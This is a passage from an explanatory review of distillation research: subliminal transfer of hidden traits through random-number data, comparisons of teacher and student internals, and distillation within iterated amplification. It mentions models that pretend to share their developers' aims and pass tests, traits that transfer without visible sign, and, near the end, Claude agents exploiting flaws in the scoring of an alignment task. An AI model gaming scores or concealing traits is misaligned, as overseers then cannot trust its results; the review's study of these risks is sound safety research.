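Long and Paulo produced the same kind of effect without a teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026). They generated lists of uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999 and trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict them. For each number, they estimated how much training on it would push the model toward naming a chosen animal instead of others. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left some numbers out of the loss.

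The original model named the elephant as its favorite animal in 17% of answers. The table shows the rate after training with different numbers left out.

| Share of numbers left out | Most anti-elephant numbers | Most pro-elephant numbers | Numbers chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 18–21% |
| 27% | 80% | about 0% | 18–21% |
| 50% | 92% | about 0% | 18–21% |

The same procedure raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, but it barely worked for polar bears. No owl-loving or elephant-loving model influenced the numbers, so the student must already be able to turn numbers into a preference. A biased teacher passes on its preference by changing which numbers the student sees, and carefully leaving out some numbers can have the same effect.

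The useful numbers in this experiment differed between models, and even between copies trained by the same recipe with different random seeds or orders of data, as the accidental account would predict. Leaving out any tenth of the ranked numbers changed the elephant rate roughly in proportion to that tenth's place in the ranking, so the effect didn't depend on a few special tokens. This shows that a student can acquire a preference from many small pushes spread across its data. It doesn't contradict Schrodi and colleagues, because their divergence tokens are places where a teacher's bias has an effect, and random numbers have no such places.

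Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and aren't sure why the method works. Their ranking was much less effective when they computed it from the original model, and leaving out the anti-elephant numbers then raised the rate only to between 25% and 28%. The best ranking came from a copy that had already trained on all the random numbers, so the numbers that make the model favor elephants seem to change as it trains.

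### Must teacher and student share a starting point?

The theorem assumes shared starting weights, but it doesn't prove that transfer is impossible without them. The evidence that transfer usually fails in that case comes from Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Numbers from the GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no effect on Qwen, and most pairs of different GPT models didn't reliably pass on preferences. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training.

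In the digit experiment, students didn't need to share all of the teacher's initial weights. Brockers and colleagues gave them the teacher's initial output layers but new random hidden layers, and the students still learned digits from noise if they had enough auxiliary outputs. So did students with an extra layer or a convolutional design. Matching the auxiliary outputs on many noise images forces the student to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer, which the shared digit outputs can then turn into digit predictions. With new random digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance. Li and colleagues' failure with a different start fits this explanation, since their student didn't share the teacher's output layers either. A shared start wasn't always enough, because when the last hidden layer was very wide, the output weights drifted during training and the effect collapsed.

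Tang and colleagues ran the broadest test in language models. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose versions differ in their starting weights, the order of their training text or the text itself. They gave teachers a favorite animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and counted how many students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student. The last two columns show only those students' gains over a matched control, in percentage points.

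| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same start, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
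| OLMo, different start, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, different start and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than expected by chance, so transfer doesn't require shared weights, text, size or architecture, though it is usually much weaker without them. The figures come from large sweeps over training settings, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often appeared after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the same contrast in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers and a Qwen student in 57% to 80%. With a handful of runs per pair,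 Cloud and colleagues could easily have missed such small cross-model effects.

A failed transfer between two models is also weak evidence about shared weights, because models differ in how well they teach traits and how well they learn them. Tang and colleagues paired saved versions of Pythia from different points in its training. Training on numbers generated by one mid-training version gave later versions a stronger preference than it gave that version itself. Two scores for each version, one as a teacher and one as a student, explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer when combined with a correction for versions close in training.

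Some transfer between different models needs no hidden connection. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, a preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even if the text never mentions an animal. When they used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer, and nearly eliminated it when a small Pythia model taught a larger one.

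Number lists can also carry part of the signal in how often each number appears, regardless of order. The researchers replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random according to how often the biased teacher chose each number first. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier work on larger models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so how much order matters seems to vary with the model.

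The small effects between unrelated models are evidence against a purely accidental mapping, because networks with different starting points should have different accidental mappings. The steering account is consistent with both findings. Its hypothesis is that a trait's vector affects a model's output partly in ways that other models share and partly in ways specific to that model, and that numbers mostly carry the model-specific effects. In tests of this account, a vector from one model usually helped predict the same model's biased numbers, while OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

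The same researchers reported that transfer needed an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. That would have been a problem for the theorem, which assumes plain gradient descent. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent on small batches of data, even when they trained all the weights, though they needed a much higher learning rate.

The strong transfer within one model probably has the same cause as Stanton and colleagues' finding that students copy a teacher almost perfectly if they start close enough to its final weights. This is an inference, since neither set of experiments covered the other's setting. In most number experiments, the teacher is the student's own starting model with a prompt or a little extra training, so the student begins very close to it. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't help Stanton and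 colleagues' students, presumably because the teacher's weights had changed a lot during training. If this explanation is right, students benefit from being close to the teacher's current weights, and a shared starting point helps only while the teacher is still near it. Closeness can't explain the weak transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, because their weights don't correspond.

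## Similarity inside the networks

Comparing two networks' weights rarely shows whether they work the same way. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Networks of different sizes also have no corresponding weights to compare. Researchers therefore compare activations, the numbers that the neurons produce for each input, or test which parts of each network a task depends on.

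### Centered kernel alignment

The most common measure of internal similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It treats two layers as similar if they find the same pairs of inputs alike. The researcher runs a set of inputs through both networks and records one layer's activations from each as matrices X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average,

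CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the cosine between two tables, one for each network, which hold the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons, and reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged.

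CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. But a later layer can rely on a direction in which the activations vary little. For example, a teacher with two neurons might answer A whenever the second is positive, even if the second varies much less than the first.

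| Network | Neuron 1 on four images | Neuron 2 on the same images | CKA with teacher | Same answers as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 100% |
| Student without the second neuron's signal | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Student with the second neuron scaled up | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | 0.20 | 100% |

The first student's CKA is almost perfect, even though it can't distinguish image 1 from image 2, or image 3 from image 4, and so must disagree with the teacher on one image in each pair. The second student's CKA is low, even though it computes exactly the teacher's function if its next layer uses a weight a tenth as large.

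Both problems occur in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted the smallest directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA registered a bigger difference from the original than it does between two BERTs trained from different random weights. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier using that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining difference, registered the change at about 85%. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes an experiment that shows the opposite problem, in which moving a single example drove the CKA of two identical sets of activations almost to zero without making the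 classes harder to separate.

A CKA score also needs a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of CKA can be too high when the number of inputs is limited. It also notes that an unbiased version corrects this, so that a score near zero means no more similarity than chance. The correction doesn't remove the similarity that any two networks acquire by learning the same task. As with top-1 agreement, only a comparison with a control student can show how much of the score comes from the teacher. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, so it is unclear how much agreement a CKA of 0.9 implies.

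### Probes and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, as Ding and colleagues did with sentiment. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Probes that succeed on both teacher and student therefore don't show that the two use the information in the same way.

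Ablation, or switching off a component, directly tests whether the network uses it. The researcher replaces the output of one part of the network, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between words), with an average that carries no information about the particular input, and measures how much worse the network does on a task. The parts that matter, and the connections between them, make up the circuit for that task. Ablation gives causal evidence, but only for one task at a time, and it can miss a part if another part takes over its work.

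### Similar activations, different answers

Stanton and colleagues also measured CKA when comparing ResNet-20 students started from random weights with students started from the teacher's initial weights. The table gives averages over ten runs. A ResNet-20 has three stages, or groups of layers.

| Student's starting weights | Test agreement | KL divergence | CKA, stage 1 | CKA, stage 2 | CKA, stage 3 |
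|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.17% | 0.836 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Teacher's initial weights | 77.10% | 0.838 | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.890 |

Stanton and colleagues read this as a slight gain in internal similarity with no gain in fidelity. The gain is doubtful, because in every stage it is smaller than the spread between runs. The results are more useful as evidence that networks with similar activations can still give many different answers, since both groups have a CKA of around 0.9 with their teacher but disagree with it on 23% of test images. Stanton and colleagues didn't report CKA for a control student, so the scores may be no higher than those of two ResNet-20s trained separately on the same photographs.

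### GPT-2 and its half-depth student

DistilGPT-2 is a public student of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 6 layers instead of 12 and 82 million weights instead of 124 million. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the circuits the two models use to continue a sequence such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They scored each model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next number minus that of the last number given. GPT-2 scored 6.1, which means it was about 450 times as likely to give the correct number as to repeat the last one. DistilGPT-2 scored 3.8, or about 43 times as likely.

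They kept a component in the circuit if ablating it lowered the score by at least 20%. With everything outside the circuit ablated, each model lost less than a fifth of its score, and with only the circuit ablated, both models slightly preferred the wrong answer. The table shows how much of its score each model lost without particular heads, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

| What the head does | GPT-2's head | Loss without it | DistilGPT-2's head | Loss without it |
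|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | 28% | None found | |
| Detects numerals | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves numerals to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Attends to the last numeral to find the next | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student depends much more on each head than the teacher does. Haskins and Adams also found signs that the student had merged parts of its teacher. GPT-2 works out the next number in the feed-forward blocks of layers 9 and 10, and a single block in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 resembles both, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. Another GPT-2 block pushes the model toward repeating the last number, and the student has no counterpart. They found the same pattern of dropped parts and heavier reliance in BERT and DistilBERT, and in an 8-billion-weight Llama model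 and a student half its size. On average, ablating a component hurt the student's performance between 2.6 and 4 times as much as the teacher's. Some of this difference is expected, because a model with half as many heads will lose about twice as much from each one if both models spread the work evenly.

To avoid comparing circuits by hand, Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. They match each teacher component to the student component with the most similar activations, S, and measure each component's influence, I, as the damage from ablating it divided by the largest such damage in that model. The score is the average over matched pairs of

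S · (1 − |I(teacher) − I(student)|)

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 1.0 and 0.6 contributes 0.54. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.945 on number sequences, compared with 0.765 for GPT-2 and the unrelated DistilBERT.

The score seems a poor guide to whether the student can do the task. When Haskins and Adams wrote the numbers as words, GPT-2's logit difference was 3.8 and DistilGPT-2's was −1.6, so the student gave the wrong word about five times the probability of the right one. Its alignment score was still 0.940. They take such results as evidence that performance differences are an unreliable sign of internal alignment. But the score could also miss the differences that matter, since most components have little influence on any one task and so match in influence almost automatically.

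*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the same two models on two other tasks. In one, the model must supply the indirect object of a sentence, as in "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle to", where the answer is Mary. In the other, it must supply a plausible end date, as in "The war lasted from the year 1504 to the year 15", where any number above 04 is right.

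| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object, logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| End date, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| End date, probability on valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

The student identified the indirect object less than 50% of the time, which is worse than choosing a name at random. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student favors the name that appears twice. One student head had attention patterns resembling those of three teacher heads that copy the right name, with correlations as high as 0.78, but it didn't attend to the right name in particular. The models' activations were also very similar overall, even though the student had completely lost this skill. With layers paired by relative depth, the unbiased CKA was almost exactly 1 in the early layers, 0.97 in the middle and 0.79 in the late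 ones, averaging 0.92.

On end dates, the student's layer 4, head 1 attends to the text in nearly the same way as GPT-2's layer 9, head 1, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this an active remapping, in which distillation moved a late-layer computation into the student, which has fewer layers. They conclude that a circuit survives if the student has enough layers for its essential steps.

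A simpler explanation is that the student began with copies of its teacher's heads. DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention. The three heads that Haskins and Adams matched have the same head number in both models, which would happen by luck only once in 1,728 times if each match were random. The matches are what one would expect if the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9. Distillation probably just left these heads intact. Copying probably also explains the near-perfect CKA in early layers. Llama's student, which had the highest alignment scores of all, is likewise the teacher with some of its layers removed and then trained further.

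Neither study included a control student, such as the same half-depth model trained on ordinary text without the teacher's outputs. These circuit comparisons therefore describe the student well but can't show which similarities came from distillation and which were already in the copied layers.

### Features in distilled reasoning models

Ablating heads one by one is impractical in large models, so researchers also break activations down into features, directions that tend to represent something recognizable, such as a programming language or an expression of doubt. A sparse crosscoder is a network that learns one list of features for several models at once. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and the relative lengths of these directions show whether the models share the feature. When comparing two models, if a feature's direction has almost no length in one, only the other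 uses it.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of its model R1. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on 400 million tokens. Each distilled model shared most features with its original, though the largest pair seemed to have more unshared ones. Features particular to the distilled models included one for catching a mistake, often at the word "Wait", and one for checking a calculation.

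Ablating the features that fire on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" made the distilled models much less likely to write those words and barely affected the same models before distillation. Strengthening one feature made a model deliberate at length over 5 − 1, and strengthening another made it answer a different problem quickly. Baek and Tegmark compared each student with the same model before distillation, not with R1, so their results show what distillation changed in the student but not whether the change made it work more like its teacher.

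Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, included the teacher in the crosscoder as well. They distilled three teachers into the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that Baek and Tegmark had studied, and compared the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. They found no feature that belonged mainly to the distilled student. Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features of their own, and the student acquired none of them. Of the features the student used often, over 98% changed in frequency by less than 20%.

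Distillation changed how often the student used some shared features, and in one setting it brought those frequencies close to the teacher's. Compared with the student before distillation, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the distilled student and 34% less often in the teacher. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often in the distilled student and 52% more often in the teacher. This is direct evidence of internal copying, but it comes from the easiest case, where the teacher was a further-trained version of the student. With one of the larger teachers, the student hardly changed.

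The two studies seem to disagree about whether distillation creates features, for at least two possible reasons. First, Baek and Tegmark's crosscoder limits the number of active features with a penalty that, as Yu and colleagues point out, can make shared features look as if they belong to one model. Yu and colleagues used a different method to avoid this. Second, Yu and colleagues' student had already learned from R1's text, while Baek and Tegmark's comparison included that first, much larger step. Other researchers cited by Yu and colleagues did find new features after training on solutions from a separate, stronger model.

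### Training the student on the teacher's circuit

If matching outputs doesn't produce matching circuits, a developer can also train the student to match the teacher's circuits. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this in *Circuit Distillation* with a Llama teacher of 8 billion weights and students of 1 and 3 billion. They used two tasks for which earlier researchers had identified circuits. One was to say which object is in which box after reading a description. The other was to say where a character believes an object is after someone moved it while the character was away.

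The method has three steps.

1. Ablate each relevant head in both models and record the accuracy that remains.
2. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose ablation has the most similar effect.
3. Train the student's circuit heads, 11% to 15% of all its heads, on the teacher's answers plus a penalty of 1 − CKA for every pair, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

The pairing rule is cruder than it sounds because Wadhwa and colleagues measure the effect of ablating a teacher head against the student's normal accuracy. That baseline cancels out of the comparison, so the rule pairs heads whose ablation leaves the two models equally accurate. It would match a head whose ablation takes the teacher from 85% to 70% with one whose ablation takes the student from 72% to 70%, though the first matters far more to its model.

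The table gives accuracy in percent. The teacher scored 85 on boxes and 76 on beliefs.

| Student's training | Boxes, 1 billion | Boxes, 3 billion | Beliefs, 1 billion | Beliefs, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 72 | 55 | 58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 75 | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| Soft labels, all weights | 76 | 78 | 61 | 63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 73 | 77 | 59 | 62 |
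| Same, plus CKA on whole layers | 74 | 79 | 59 | 63 |
| Same, plus CKA on paired heads | 77 | 82 | 64 | 65 |
| Same, plus CKA on randomly paired heads | 58 | 63 | 49 | 49 |

Matching paired heads gave the best result in every column, but beat soft labels by only 1 to 4 points. Its advantage over using the teacher's answers alone was statistically significant on 1,000 examples. With random pairing, students did worse than with no training, so the choice of pairs matters, even if the rule for choosing them is crude.

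Wadhwa and colleagues then checked whether the smaller student had learned the teacher's way of tracking boxes. The CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71 after circuit distillation, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. This is weak evidence by itself, because circuit distillation rewarded it directly. Measures that weren't in the loss are better evidence. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the right box. The student's paired heads put 37% of their attention on that object before training, 44% after training on answers alone and 56% after circuit distillation. The rank correlation between the importance of the student's heads and that of their teacher counterparts rose from 0.18 to 0.55 after circuit distillation, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

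The method requires access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit for the skill, and a student that already has a weak form of the skill. It suits copying a narrow skill much better than copying the teacher in general.

### Do different mechanisms lead to different answers elsewhere?

A student can compute its answers differently from its teacher and still give the same ones. For example, the student in the first table whose second neuron is ten times as large has a low CKA but computes the same function as its teacher. But a student that guesses the most repeated name where its teacher works out the grammar will answer differently on some inputs. Distillation only pushes the student toward the teacher on the distillation data, so it doesn't correct such a shortcut where the two methods agree on that data. It is therefore reasonable to expect some divergence on other inputs, but how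 much depends on the shortcut and the inputs.

Several results support this. Abnar and colleagues' convolutional student behaved very differently from its MLP teacher on shifted digits, which its training data didn't include. Haskins and Adams cite a finding by Cindy Wu and colleagues that students often rely on spurious correlations instead of their teachers' mechanisms. DistilGPT-2's failure on number words also fits, but it is weaker evidence. Its distillation data was web text, which surely contains plenty of number words, so the failure may reflect a small model's limits more than unfamiliar inputs.

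It is less clear whether internal similarity can predict such failures. Ding and colleagues tested this on networks that differ only in their random seeds. Such networks can agree closely on familiar inputs but vary widely in accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Similarity measures computed on familiar inputs sometimes predicted these differences in accuracy, but on one set of networks none did better than chance.

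Haskins and Adams recommend that a developer choosing between equally accurate students pick the one with the higher alignment score. To justify that advice, researchers would have to take students that match their teacher's outputs equally often on ordinary test data but differ in how closely they match it internally, and compare how often they agree with the teacher on unfamiliar inputs. Circuit distillation could produce such students, but Wadhwa and colleagues tested theirs only on new examples of the same two tasks, and they measured accuracy, not agreement with the teacher.

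## Distillation as the copying step in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to answer or even grade alone. A person answers them slowly with help from copies of a model, and developers train a new model to give the same answers quickly. Copies of the new model then help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. People have reason to trust the fast model only if it resembles the slow process it imitates, and each round builds on the previous round's copy.

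*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person asks copies of the model about costs, risks and the riders each design would serve badly, then weighs the answers. The person and the copies together are the amplified system, and the model is trained to produce that system's final answer directly from the original question. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, describes the training as starting with small tasks that people can do alone and moving to slightly larger ones that they can break into pieces the model has already learned.

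Training a large model takes far more answers than a person could supply. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers, and use it to produce most of the training data. Each cycle thus has two imitation steps, one copying the person and one copying the whole amplified system.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) tested iterated amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program replaced the person who would break each problem into parts. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program for each problem, compared with tens of millions of examples for training on correct answers. The researchers note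 that these tests don't show whether people can break up messy real problems in the same way.

### How exact the copy has to be

Christiano and colleagues hope to end up with a model that approximates a very large team of people, and they don't assume an exact copy. In their experiments, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. Training still worked, because the amplified system only has to be somewhat better than the model alone. They also don't expect the model to work the way its teacher does. Its training data don't include how the amplified system broke up the question, and it may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Different circuits in student and teacher would therefore not count as a failure.

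In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano had already argued that an exact copy can be the wrong target. A person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking 3 seconds, and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The robot matches the person most often by failing every time. Reverse KL divergence also favors constant failure, which has a divergence of log 20, or about 3.0. Any chance of slow success, which is what the person wants from the robot, makes the divergence infinite because the person never stacks slowly. The difficulty is worse in iterated amplification, where the target keeps improving and a model of fixed size must eventually fall short of it.

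The scheme therefore needs a copy whose flaws are harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the proposal, pressed Christiano on this in a published exchange. Yudkowsky argued that a copy that behaved exactly like a good person but was slightly less clever would probably be safe, while one that merely looked human to a human judge could hide almost anything. He asked how quickly the safety guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less exact. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He aimed for a model that might make many mistakes but would never work toward a harmful goal, and he expected to need further techniques to check this.

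The main question is whether imitation errors only make the model less competent. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction. Their conclusion is about imitating people, but after the first cycle of amplification, the model imitates a person who relies on earlier models, so it applies only if those models were sound.

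### Matching the answers

Measured gaps between students and teachers are large for image classifiers. Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-56 students disagreed with teachers of the same architecture on more than a fifth of test images. Those students started from random weights, so the figure may overstate the disagreement to expect in iterated amplification, where the model can continue training from its previous version. That version has already done much of the teacher's work, and Yu and colleagues found the clearest copying when the teacher was a further-trained version of the student.

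The amplified system is a person, or a model of one, plus many calls to the current model, so as a whole it has no set of weights that the student's weights could be close to. It also improves each round while the student stays the same size, and Busbridge and colleagues found that the divergence between a student language model and its teacher grew as the teacher improved.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover every subquestion the amplified system will ask, as well as the questions people care about. Otherwise, even if the distilled model agrees with its teacher on ordinary questions, the next round relies on its answers to questions it was never trained on. Ojha and colleagues' image classifiers matched their teachers least on the kinds of images they hadn't been trained on.

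### Keeping caution and calibration

Students probably copy caution that the teacher puts into words better than caution that appears only in its probabilities. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models readily picked up ChatGPT's refusals. Nagarajan and colleagues' image students, however, were usually even less confident than their teachers on hard images, while their text students were often more confident than their teachers on easy examples. If a system consults a person whenever its confidence is low, an underconfident student would ask unnecessarily, and an overconfident one might not ask when it should. Both confidence results come from classifiers with a fixed list of answers, so they are only a guide to how a model would behave when writing a long answer.

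Iterated amplification in its 2018 form trains on one answer per question, which leaves out any uncertainty the amplified system had about that answer. Cui and Pei's student models, also trained on one answer per question, gave less varied answers than their teacher. The 2018 toy problems included a partial remedy. The hand-written program answered "?" whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so the model could learn to give that answer too. Christiano and colleagues left these answers out of the score that decided when the model moved on to harder problems, because "?" is easy to predict. A developer who cares about caution would need to score those cases.

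### Traits nobody asked for

Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits transfer reliably between models with the same or closely related origins, so these traits pass most easily when a model is trained on its own predecessors' answers. If an early version acquires an odd preference by accident, its answers to subquestions shape the amplified system's final answers, and training on these could pass the preference on. This could happen even if no answer mentions the preference, and the person can't correct a trait that leaves no visible sign. Cloud and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, since these might behave well in every test.

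The evidence comes mostly from small fine-tuned models with traits that researchers planted, and changing the system prompt sometimes made the trait disappear. In amplification the person also edits and combines the answers, which might destroy the signal, though nobody has tested this. The Gemini habits are harder to dismiss, since they passed between different models through ordinary text, even after researchers deleted the most suspicious examples.

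### What is left after ten rounds

Small losses compound if nothing repairs them. Suppose each round of distillation keeps 95% of some property, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refers to a person. After ten rounds, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) is left. If each round keeps 99%, about 90% is left, and if each round keeps 90%, about 35% is left.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

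- Every round loses the same proportion.
- Nothing outside the chain supplies the property again.
- The person's part in each round neither adds to the property nor takes from it.
- A single number describes the property.

The last assumption is doubtful because, in Mobahi and colleagues' theory of repeated self-distillation, weak patterns fade much faster than strong ones. A property could keep 95% of its average strength and still disappear from the rare cases where it matters most.

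The assumption that nothing repairs the loss is unfair to the scheme, which has a person in it for that reason. CeSIA, a French AI-safety center, presents step-by-step improvement in its textbook as a way to avoid needing a perfect design at the start. To include repair, let p be the share of the property the model has, and let the amplified system restore a fraction c of whatever is missing before the next distillation. Then

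p(next) = 0.95 × [p + c(1 − p)]

| Share of the missing part restored each round | Left after 10 rounds | Left after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8% |
| 5% | 67% | 49% |
| 20% | 81% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

If each round repairs some of the loss, the property settles at a stable level instead of continuing to decline. Even a modest repair rate matters more than the number of rounds. Christiano has made a similar argument, describing alignment as a broad basin rather than a narrow target. A model that cooperates with correction helps people find its faults, so small errors shrink.

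But a person can restore only what they notice is missing, so a hidden trait belongs in the table's top row. Christiano and colleagues also expect that a sophisticated model might take over some of the person's work, such as choosing subquestions, which would shrink the person's contribution. If the repair comes from the model copies, it weakens as they lose the property. In the simplest version, where c is proportional to p, the property dwindles to nothing unless c is above about 5.3% when the property is intact.

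Amplification can also multiply mistakes. One of the toy problems is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied many times. To answer for 32 shuffles, the program queries the model for the position after 16, then queries it again for 16 more from that position, so both answers must be right. If distillation adds a 1% chance of error at every doubling, and errors are independent and never cancel, the model gets 27% of the 32-shuffle questions wrong. At 0.1%, it gets 3% wrong. By the same arithmetic, a person who relies on ten decisions from a model that goes badly wrong 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of relying on at least one bad decision.

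To reduce failures, Christiano proposes having several copies discuss each decision and vote. If three copies each failed independently 1% of the time, a majority would fail in only 0.03% of cases. But copies of one model tend to fail together, and distillation passes on a teacher's particular mistakes, so voting would leave the failure rate close to 1%.

### Students that do better than their supervisors

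In all these calculations a departure from the teacher is a loss, but some departures are improvements. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students much more capable than the models supervising them, as a stand-in for people supervising systems cleverer than themselves. They fine-tuned large models from the GPT-4 family on labels written by small ones. To score the result, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling, and computed

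gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also score 60%, recovering none of the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as good as the 2019 model GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors and more than 40% with supervisors only slightly weaker than themselves. On judging which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task closest to how developers align models, they usually recovered only about 10%.

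Closer imitation made students less accurate. Students often agreed with their supervisors on more test questions than the supervisors got right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of one pass through the data. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers reduced this copying. For the largest student and smallest supervisor on language tasks, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which Burns and colleagues connect to Stanton and colleagues' finding that networks have trouble fitting one another's predictions.

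*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some theoretical support. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained to predict numbers beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. For classification, however, it finds that the supervisor's calibration limits the student's, so a student may become more accurate than its supervisor without gaining equally reliable confidence.

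Anthropic returned to the problem in 2026 with a Qwen student of 4 billion weights and a supervisor of 0.5 billion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. AI agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents were nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 and that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the result in production. Anthropic also found the agents exploiting flaws in the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. The 97% is good evidence that someone can find a method for one dataset, but weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

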